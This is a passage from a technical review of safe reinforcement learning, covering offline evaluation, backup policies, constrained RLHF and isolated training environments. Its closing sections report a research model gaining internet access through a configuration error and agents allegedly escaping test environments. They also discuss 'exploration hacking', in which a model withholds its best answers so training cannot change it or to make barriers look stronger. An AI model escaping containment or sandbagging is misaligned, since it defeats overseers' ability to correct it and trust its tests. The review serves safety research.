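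In simulated locomotion tasks, SOReL's predicted returns were off by an average of 120 points for one robot and 70 for another, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. SOReL's averages include only the data sets that its own check did not flag. With little data, its errors were usually underestimates. Fellows and colleagues collected the data themselves to cover a wide range of behaviour, which ordinary logs often lack.

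TOReL applies the same idea to tuning other offline algorithms. Its predictions only need to rank the settings correctly, even if the predicted values are inaccurate. Its score correlated strongly with true performance, at a statistically significant level, in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. In a ten-task comparison with standard estimators, TOReL's score met this standard in six tasks, compared with four for fitted Q-evaluation and one each for importance sampling and a doubly robust estimate. A leading online tuner needed between 5,000 and 36,000 live interactions to match TOReL on four tasks, and never matched it on a fifth.

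These results concern reward. Using the median for cost would be a mistake, because Policy B in the earlier cart example has a median cost of zero despite its collisions. A user who adapts SOReL to a cost budget should predict the mean and upper tail of the cost, and still run a separate safety test on held-out data.

### Evaluating rare, severe costs

Most of these tests check an average, which can hide the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose calling a policy tail-safe only if the CVaR of its cost at the 10% level is also within budget. To estimate this CVaR from logs, the evaluator has to weight the frequency of each cost instead of the cost itself. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) explains that importance-weighted returns have the right mean but can have the wrong variance. In the hard-push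 example, multiplying a cost of 0.5 by its weight of 3 gives 1.5, a cost that never occurs.

Harm that doesn't appear in the logs is a harder problem. Suppose a policy causes a disaster of cost 10,000 once in 10,000 episodes on average, so its expected cost is 1. Even 5,000 episodes of that policy have a 61% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimated cost is zero. A valid 95% confidence bound would then allow a disaster rate of up to 0.06% and an expected cost of up to 6. Showing that the expected cost is below 2 would take about 15,000 episodes without a disaster, and this policy would have only a 22% chance of producing them.

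With a simulator, the evaluator can take more samples from the situations that most affect the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses a short pilot run to decide where to sample more, but the pilot can miss a rare, serious outcome, which then gets too few samples. The other common approach, according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), is extrapolation, which fits a curve to the moderately bad results and extends it to worse ones. For the cart, that could mean predicting how often it would hit the end stop from how close it came in thousands of runs. This works only if collisions develop out of near misses. A sudden sensor failure would cause a collision with no near misses beforehand, and nobody yet knows how to bound the harm from such failures using logs in which they never occurred.

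## Moving from logged data to live exploration

A policy that has passed its offline tests may still be far from the best one, and the logs aren't enough to determine how far. Suppose no operator ever ran the cart's motor above 60% of its power. One cart might track its target better at 80%, while another might overheat. Both would have produced the same logs, so the engineer can't use any offline method to determine which cart they have. A pessimistic learner sensibly stays at 60%, and the engineer can only find out whether 80% is better through a live trial.

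The same problem arises when the system changes after the logging ends. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, consider robots whose motors develop faults. A robot with a weak joint has to command a stronger movement to get the usual one. If that command is too far from any in the logs, we can't expect a method that must stay close to the behaviour policy to learn it from the logs.

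### How fine-tuning breaks a constraint

The simplest way to continue from offline training is fine-tuning, which means loading the offline policy and its value networks into a standard online algorithm and training on live episodes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, tried this with a cost limit of 20 per episode. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the offline policy had a reward of 113 and a cost of 17. After 800 updates, with three live episodes per update, the reward had risen to 1,696 and the cost to 180.5, about nine times the limit. On a task in which a ball moves around a circle, 100 updates reduced the cost from 11 to 0 but also reduced the reward from 166 to 55.

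Part of the problem comes from the cost network. Offline methods deliberately inflate the cost of unfamiliar actions, and most logged steps have zero cost, so the network predicts zero cost for familiar actions and high cost for unfamiliar ones. This caution is useful offline, but the online algorithm uses the predictions as if they were accurate.

The Lagrange multiplier λ, the price on cost, causes further trouble. The online algorithm adjusts it after every update:

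$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big)$$

On the ball task, one offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, whereas online training needed about 0.65. With a step size α of 0.001, a multiplier starting at 1,500 would fall by 0.02 per update if the policy's expected cost were zero, and would take about 75,000 updates to reach 0.65. A multiplier starting at 0 would rise by 0.04 per update if the expected cost were 60, which is three times the limit, and would reach 0.65 after 17 updates, or 51 episodes.

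Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, uses the logs to re-estimate the offline policy's values without the penalties before live training begins. It also adjusts the multiplier according to the size and trend of the constraint violation. On HalfCheetah, it reached a reward of 1,344 with a cost of 19.2 after 800 updates. The cost can still jump early in live training. In one test, it rose from 17 under the offline policy to 60 after 100 updates.

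### Staying within reach of a backup

A backup policy can prevent many of these violations by taking over before the system reaches the limit. The procedure is:

1. Start from the policy that passed the offline tests. Keep one copy unchanged as the backup and let the learner improve another.
2. Before each live action, predict what would happen if the learner took it and the backup then took over.
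3. Allow the action only if the backup could still meet the safety requirement. Otherwise the backup acts.
4. After each episode, add the new data to the model of the system.
5. Work out again where the backup can recover, retrain the learner and repeat. As the model becomes more certain, the permitted region widens.

As in the feasibility methods for offline learning, the next state must be safe, and the backup must be able to keep the system safe from there. Suppose the cart is 0.3 metres from the end stop, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and the backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs 0.25 metres to stop, but at 1.2 metres per second it would need 0.36 metres, so an action that speeds it up that much makes a collision inevitable. *SAFTER* (2026) therefore requires the backup's whole predicted path to stay safe and to end in a state from which the backup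 can keep the system safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allows a state only if the backup can, with high probability, return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. GoSafeOpt applies the same idea to controller tuning.

### SOOPER: when to hand over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) turns this procedure into an algorithm called SOOPER. Its backup policy must meet the cost budget under every model of the system that is plausible given the initial evidence. The user can train such a policy from logged data inside a learned model, with a penalty for uncertain predictions. If a simulator is available, the user can vary physical properties such as the length of a pole, and add to the cost wherever the variants predict different next states.

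At step $t$ of a live episode, SOOPER lets the learner take action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < \kappa$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in this episode. $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup. At every predicted step, it adds a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has cost 4 so far. The model predicts a further cost of 3, plus an uncertainty penalty of 4. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, so the backup takes over. If more episodes nearby reduce the penalty to 1, the total falls to 8 and SOOPER permits the same action.

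### How optimism drives the learning

SOOPER trains the learner in simulated episodes inside its model, where mistakes do no harm. Each episode ends where the backup would have taken over in reality, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from there. This encourages the learner to avoid a hand-over whenever it can safely do better than the backup. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner still incurred high safety costs on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car.

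The learner also earns a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty, which draws it towards unfamiliar situations during planning. The live check uses a pessimistic estimate, so the same uncertainty makes an action harder to approve. Some earlier methods first explore without regard to reward and look for a good policy afterwards, as StageOpt does for controller settings. SOOPER looks for a good policy while it explores, which makes it possible to bound the reward lost during learning.

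### What the SOOPER theorems assume

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within κ in every episode. The regret theorem bounds the total reward lost over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by a constant times

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most information that the data could provide about the system. If $\Gamma$ grows only logarithmically, average regret falls to zero. If it grows like a power of $N$, that power must be below 1/7, or the bound says nothing about long runs.

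The theorems rely on these main assumptions:

- The noise in the system's motion is normally distributed, with the same variance everywhere.
- The user knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the dynamics.
- The model's confidence bounds contain the true dynamics in every episode.
- The backup meets the budget under every plausible model, and its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

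The assumption about the backup is demanding because it covers states that only the learner would reach. The RKHS norm is as hard to find here as in safe Bayesian optimisation. The theoretical penalty is also very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, an uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 6 to the cost of a single step. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat the penalty's size as a hyperparameter and use an ensemble of neural networks as the model, so the theorems don't strictly cover those runs.

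Like every expected-cost guarantee, this one allows bad episodes. Wendl and colleagues list limits on the probability of reaching particular states as future work.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, training the backup under inaccurate physics and then continuing to learn under the correct physics. For the race car, the training simulator ignored the interaction between tyres and ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within budget. The competitors included SAILR, which also uses a backup, and two standard CMDP solvers. In a further test, the backup was trained on two million logged steps of a navigation task, and SOOPER again stayed within budget and earned more reward than the others.

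In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car making 60 control decisions per second had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a backup that came from a simulator and kept the measured cost within budget. Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a backup trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on the backup without exceeding the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have hit a tyre and still met the budget.

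A good backup can also speed up learning. In one navigation task, the target was smaller than the one used to train the backup. Learners that started from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes. A learner that started from the trained policy, and whose only emergency response was to brake, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Failure-Aware RL

In *Failure-Aware RL* (January 2026), Li, Lei and colleagues aim to reduce accidents on robot arms but do not guarantee safety. They count events that require a person to step in, such as a ball rolling out of reach. Before live training, they train a task policy, a recovery policy and a world model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. During live training, the task policy keeps learning while the other two stay fixed, and the recovery policy acts whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

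In four simulated tasks, this reduced failed episodes by 43.6% on average, compared with the same fine-tuning algorithm without recovery. Between 879 and 3,393 episodes per million steps still failed, depending on the task. Looking ahead with the world model helped most in the rolling-ball task, where a simpler risk predictor led to 92% more failures.

On a real robot arm, with 50 training episodes for each of three tasks, failures fell by 73.1%. Returns rose by 11.3% on average during training. The unprotected algorithm's returns rose by about 15%, but they started lower and, in two of the three tasks, also finished lower. The evidence is therefore much stronger for fewer failures than for faster learning.

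The world model has to learn from failures, so Li and colleagues steered the real arm into them by remote control. Collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. This is practical with a ball and a few objects, but nobody could collect such data from patients.

### Learning online without a backup

Lagrangian methods can also learn a CMDP policy entirely online, but they tend to violate the limit early because the penalty on cost rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) compared two established methods on simulated navigation with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Constrained policy optimisation and LAMBDA, a Lagrangian method that learns a model, each needed about 1.5 million steps, or roughly 1,500 episodes of 1,000 steps, to meet the budget.

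Their own method, CERL, learns an ensemble of models from camera images and judges each policy by the model that predicts the highest cost. It maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\Big(\kappa - \max_i J_c(\pi, p_i)\Big)$$

where $p_i$ are the models and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. With $\eta = 1$, a policy with 10 units of budget to spare gains 2.3, and one with 0.01 to spare loses 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the worst predicted cost approaches the budget, whereas enough reward can outweigh any violation at a fixed Lagrangian price.

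CERL was the only one of the three methods to stay within budget throughout learning, though LAMBDA earned slightly more reward in one task. But CERL needs a safe starting policy and doesn't deliberately explore to widen the set of safe policies. As and colleagues concede that its optimiser's assumptions are so hard to meet that a general guarantee is practically impossible.

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to individual actions. Their agent counts how often each action has led to each outcome. From these counts it estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the variance $V$ of that estimate. It permits an action if

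$$\bar\varrho + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}} \le \Phi_{\max}$$

Here $\bar\varrho$ is the estimated risk, $C$ is the required confidence and $\Phi_{\max}$ is the highest acceptable risk. For an estimated risk of 2% with a standard deviation of 2%, requiring 90% confidence gives a bound of 8%. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state, so more actions gradually pass.

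### A bound on total violations

Some online methods guarantee only that violations add up slowly. As and colleagues cite work from 2020 by Efroni and colleagues, who proved such bounds for small CMDPs. A typical bound has the form

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_n) - \kappa\big) \le c\sqrt{N}$$

With $c = 1$ and 10,000 episodes, the total excess can be 100, and all of it could come at the start, as with the regret bounds for risk-averse learners. SOOPER's theorem requires $J_c(\pi_n) \le \kappa$ for every $n$, so it allows no excess.

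### What a tighter threshold costs

Suppose the cart has to learn a fast turn near the end of the rail and needs 100 completed attempts. It approaches the turn at slow, medium and fast speeds equally often, and the learner's collision risks at these speeds are 1%, 5% and 20%. The backup takes over before the turn if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. For simplicity, assume that the predictions are correct and that attempts at all three speeds are equally informative.

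| Hand-over threshold | Episodes needed | Hand-overs | Expected collisions, perfect backup | Expected collisions, backup fails in 3% of hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 10% | 150 | 50 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 300 | 200 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.5% | never finishes | every episode | 0 | 3 per 100 episodes |

With a perfect backup, tightening the threshold from 25% to 2% prevents almost eight collisions but triples the training time. At 0.5% the learner never attempts the turn. With a backup that sometimes fails, the 2% threshold causes more collisions in total than the 10% threshold, because training takes twice as long and relies on the backup four times as often.

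Mitta and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated slippery bridge. When the agent had a rough prior idea of how it moves and a risk limit of 33%, it crossed in an average of 424 of 500 episodes and failed in 32. Lowering the limit to 1% reduced crossings to 385 and failures to 0.5. When the agent could also move diagonally, the same change reduced crossings from 445 to 18 and failures from 39 to 15.

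Without prior knowledge, the agent failed more often under the stricter limit, about 139 times per 500 episodes at 1% compared with 54 at 33%. Every action near a hazard looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random and, if nothing bad happened, kept repeating it. In one experiment, it stayed near a hazard until it slipped.

### Poor backups

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, studied an unreliable recovery policy on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. Their method still had 43 times fewer training falls than PPO without a recovery policy. On two other robots, it had 255 and 21 times fewer. These figures don't account for training the recovery policy, which they did separately in simulation.

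A backup distorts the training data. If the algorithm treats the backup's actions as the learner's own, it updates the learner towards the wrong behaviour. SafeExplorer calculates the policy update only from steps that the learner controlled, and imitates the backup only where a recovery succeeded. The learner trains with the backup present, so its results may not hold if an engineer later switches the backup off. SafeExplorer also widens the permitted region on a fixed schedule, whether or not the backup can recover from the new states.

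*RECREG* (2026) trains the backup alongside the learner, so the region the backup can keep safe grows as it improves. But the backup is weakest early in training, when the learner also makes the most mistakes. Offline acceptance tests don't solve this problem, because they mostly measure how a backup performs from its usual starting states, while in live exploration it takes over partway through the learner's manoeuvre. Nobody yet has a good way to test these takeovers without creating dangerous situations.

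### Wrong models and changed conditions

A hand-over rule can also fail because the risk prediction is wrong. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore hands over when the predicted risk is high or when the network has too little evidence for its prediction. In tests that included plugging in a USB connector with a real robot, it had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than a method that relies on predicted risk alone. It does not guarantee zero violations. The measure of evidence comes from the same network as the prediction, so it can be wrong too. SOOPER's ensemble has a similar weakness, since its networks can all make the same wrong prediction.

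Changed conditions can invalidate a backup that used to work. If wear reduces the cart's braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, stopping from 1 metre per second takes 0.33 metres instead of 0.25, so a cart moving at that speed 0.3 metres from the end stop can no longer stop in time. SOOPER tolerated random disturbances of up to 0.25 on actions that range from −1 to 1, but a lasting change is harder to handle. Its theoretical analysis is restricted to models that agree with the data from every episode so far, so data collected before the brakes wore down may rule out the model that is now correct.

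Ayabe and colleagues prepare a policy for faults by disturbing its actions during fine-tuning. This made simulated legged robots more robust, especially when the disturbances in training matched those in the test. Doing the same on a real machine would require causing faults on purpose, and it wouldn't cover faults that nobody had thought to include. As in safe Bayesian optimisation, the system would have to stop relying on old evidence of safety, and how soon it should do so is an open question.

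## Applying these methods to language models and agents

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or, for an agent, a command to a software tool. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, but a trial is often only a piece of text that nobody acts on. Exploration can do harm only if the model's output reaches something outside the training program.

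### How a language model explores

In each training step, the program gives the model a prompt, samples several answers at random and scores them. It then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Most versions also charge the model for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

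$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.46 points for an answer that has become 100 times as likely as before.

Language model training does not use a confidence bound to check whether an answer is safe to try. Plain text does not need one, because the training program scores each answer and then discards it. Harmful text during training mainly affects the people who read and label it. The larger danger comes after release, when users receive the model's answers.

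Agents are different because their commands take effect during training. If one sampled command in 100,000 damaged a live system, a run with ten million commands would do damage about 100 times, however safe the final agent was.

### A separate cost for harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained Markov decision process to language models. Crowdworkers labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

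The helpfulness rankings train a reward model and the safety data train a cost model $C$. For a pair in which answer $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1C(y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2C(y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term fits the ranking. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

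Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. They constrained the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier that rises when the average is too high. They ran three rounds of this procedure on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings, but deliberately looking for failures is sensible when a failure is only text.

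Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's ratings from human judges correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and about 80% on harmlessness. These results are strong evidence that the whole procedure works, but not that the multiplier caused the improvement.

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost term, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. But a multiplier acts like a fixed weight once it settles, and the test included no weight between 2 and 5. The advantage may only be that the multiplier finds a good weight without a search. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

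Under any expected-cost limit, safe answers can offset harmful ones. If 98% of answers have a cost of −3 and 2% have a cost of 50, the average is −1.94, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety separately for each prompt and answer. If only costs above zero count, the harmful 2% add 1 to the average and the safe answers can't offset it.

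Other successors avoid sampling new answers by building on direct preference optimisation, which trains on recorded pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a cost limit to this method, and SafeDPO (2025) also solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. Both methods are language-model counterparts of constrained offline policy optimisation and share its weakness, since the recorded pairs provide no evidence about kinds of answer missing from the data. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

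### A safety test before release

Safe RLHF gives no confidence level for its cost limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one with a Seldonian test on held-out prompts. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate under a stricter limit:

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \kappa$$

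$$K = 4\,\frac{t_{B}}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_{n}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of samples in a training batch, $n$ is the number of held-out prompts, and each $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence. The candidate then answers the held-out prompts, and the algorithm returns the candidate only if it passes the test.

This test is much easier than the offline tests for robots and patients, because the developer can run the new model itself on thousands of prompts without hurting anyone and does not need to reweight data from an older policy. With 4,000 prompts and 90% confidence, the model passes if the mean is at least 0.02 standard deviations below the limit. The training rule requires a margin of 0.69 standard deviations for a batch of 64, so a candidate that meets it should nearly always pass.

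In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this result would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the permitted 10%, but the trials all resampled the same data set. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the cautious training worked but not whether the test would catch an unsafe model. In a separate comparison with five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, but Chittepu and colleagues ran each case only once.

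GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. The harmlessness margin is borderline statistically significant.

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the average output of a learned cost model, which may differ from actual harm. HC-RLHF trains that model on rankings alone, without the two terms that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. Rankings determine only differences between costs, so a cost of zero need not be the boundary between harmless and harmful. The proof also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

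### Reducing the worst answers

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is well suited to reducing rare, severe harm. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) optimises CVaR to reduce rare toxic output, and tests the method on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The method needs a separate training run for each risk level.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, put the tail into the constraint. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the starting model's answers, and compares them quantile by quantile:

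$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; m$$

A share $q$ of answers have a cost of at most $Q(q)$, and $m$ is the required improvement. The weights $w$ set how much each quantile counts. Equal weights count all quantiles equally, CVaR weights count only the highest-cost answers, and exponential weights increase smoothly with cost.

The constraint counts improvements and ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose every answer from the starting model has a cost of 0, and the new model's answers have a cost of −30 in the better half and 20 in the worse half. With equal weights, the left side of the constraint is 15, which satisfies a required improvement of 10 even though half the answers are more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues say that these increases in cost usually shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

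They trained a model with three billion parameters and averaged the results over three runs. The last column comes from HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and another language model judged the responses.

| Training | Safe answers, by the cost model | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | lower | 12% and 68% |
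| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | similar | 38% and 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | lower | 29% and 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | similar | 28% and 20% |

With equal weights, RAD does no better than Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from emphasising the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. The exponential version looks like the best compromise. The gains on HarmBench are small. The first column uses the same cost model as the training, so it probably overstates how well all the trained models do.

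The right risk level may also depend on the use, since a medical assistant needs more caution than a creative writing tool. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the CVaR level τ as an input. For each training prompt, the algorithm draws a level at random, and a second network predicts the score below which the worst fraction τ of answers fall. The algorithm then applies the CVaR formula to the sampled answers. Setting τ inside the model's parameters controlled the risk more reliably than writing it in the prompt. On models with up to eight billion parameters, the single model came close to the performance of models each trained for one level.

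Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and then average over prompts, which can hide a dangerous prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces an answer worth −100 and all other answers are worth 0, their objective is −0.1 at any τ. Pooling the answers across prompts, as RAD does, and then averaging the worst 1% would give −10.

### Searching for better answers

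For mathematics and programming, the usual worry is that a model explores too little. It settles on one reliable approach and stops sampling others that could solve harder problems. Risk-seeking objectives, which researchers applied to reasoning in 2025, reverse the sign of entropic risk:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta R}\big]$$

Suppose one approach always earns half marks, and another earns full marks 20% of the time and otherwise nothing. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so ordinary training favours the first. At η = 5 their risk-seeking scores are 0.5 and 0.68, so risk-seeking training favours the second. This is useful if a program can check eight attempts and keep the best, since at least one attempt using the second approach earns full marks 83% of the time. It would be a bad objective for an agent on a live system, because it gives little weight to failures.

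None of the training methods above uses safe Bayesian optimisation. A Gaussian process can't usefully certify settings of billions of weights one at a time. It could model a few training settings, such as β and the cost limit, but a bad trial would produce a bad language model that the developer can test and delete. This makes the constraint one of feasibility rather than safety, as defined earlier, so ordinary constrained optimisation is enough. Certifying each trial would be easier to justify when tuning a live service that people depend on.

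### Isolated training environments

An agent's commands are too varied for most of the guarantees in the earlier sections to apply. Nobody has a Lipschitz constant for the effect of a line of code, because changing one character can make a harmless command destructive. A backup policy is also difficult to define, because an agent can't take back a message it has sent or data it has leaked.

Developers therefore usually train the agent in an isolated environment, where it works on copies of files and services, and the program resets everything afterwards. They don't need to predict what each command will do, as long as the isolation holds whatever the agent tries. The drawback is distribution shift, because the copies never quite match the real systems that the agent will use later.

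The barrier can fail, and an agent that tries many actions may find its weak point. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles this risk. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

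OpenAI lost eleven days of learning to the pause. This traded performance for safety, and it resembles switching to a backup policy in safe exploration. Once the barrier had failed, OpenAI could no longer assume that a bad action would be harmless, so it stopped training until it had closed the gap. Nobody can calculate whether the pause was worth the lost learning, because that would require an estimate of the harm that further training might have done.

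In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had also announced an earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the continuing compute overhead of that monitoring at 20%. Developers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Days before OpenAI announced the monitoring, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its own safeguards held.

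OpenAI now trains without live internet access, and teams of its models test the barriers by trying to get out. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts staff and pauses the work. Staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt, and the output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. That default is sound, since a safeguard should still work when the control system fails. But software can do a lot in 35 seconds. EconoTimes also notes that OpenAI doesn't claim its environments are impossible to breach. California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, agents escaped from test environments.

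Models move from research to employee use, and then to public release, only after a safety review at each step. Employee use corresponds to the start of live exploration because it is when a model first gets access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should also have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that such safety arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

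### Do constraints only change the goal?

Some AI safety researchers object that constrained optimisation isn't really about exploration. They argue that a cost limit, like a penalty subtracted from the reward, is another way to specify the learner's goal, and that a learner with a better goal can still do harm while learning how to reach it.

Most of the language-model methods above seem to make the final policy safer without making exploration safe. Safe RLHF raises its Lagrange multiplier only after the model has produced harmful answers, and HC-RLHF tests only the finished candidate. This unsafe exploration is tolerable because the answers are only text. Using the same training loop for an agent with live tools would not make its trials safe.

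The objection doesn't apply to methods that restrict each trial in advance, because they constrain the learning process whatever the final goal is. SafeOpt tests only settings it has certified as safe, and SOOPER switches to its backup policy before the expected cost exceeds the budget.

Safe exploration is harder to ensure in agents that have learned to experiment. A coding agent may run an unfamiliar command to see what it does, because similar experiments helped it finish earlier tasks. The command is then part of the agent's strategy rather than a random mistake that training will remove. This makes exploration difficult to separate from pursuit of the goal, and assigning a cost to harmful commands changes both. A limit on cost in every episode covers deliberate experiments as well as random ones, but only for harms that the cost function measures, and an agent that experiments deliberately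 will find more of the harmful actions that the function misses.

### When the model influences its own exploration

In SafeOpt, a fixed rule outside the robot determines each trial, but a language model generates its own trials, so training can reinforce only what the model produces. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the danger of "exploration hacking", in which a model withholds its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour.

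If a language model gives a certain kind of answer 5% of the time, 8,000 samples will contain about 400 examples that training can reinforce or discourage. If the model gives that answer only once in 100,000 attempts, there is a 92% chance that the 8,000 samples contain none. Training then has no examples of the answer to reinforce or discourage, even if the reward and cost models are perfect.

The guarantees in the earlier sections don't cover this case. Regret bounds assume that the algorithm tries uncertain actions. HC-RLHF's test assumes that answers to test prompts are a fair sample of later behaviour, which is false if the model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

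UK AISI wants researchers to find out whether models withhold their best answers during training in practice. It suggests training some models to withhold answers so that researchers can test which countermeasures work. Another proposal is to sample many answers from a trusted model and measure how much the best one improves as the number of samples grows. This gives a rough minimum for what a stronger model should discover in training, and a model that falls short deserves suspicion. Researchers could also reward varied answers or penalise drift from the starting model, but if the starting model already withheld its best answers, the penalty would preserve that behaviour.

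Isolation limits the harm a model can do, whatever its reasons, as long as the barrier holds. But developers test the barrier partly by asking their models to break out, and a model that did not try its hardest would make the barrier look stronger than it is.
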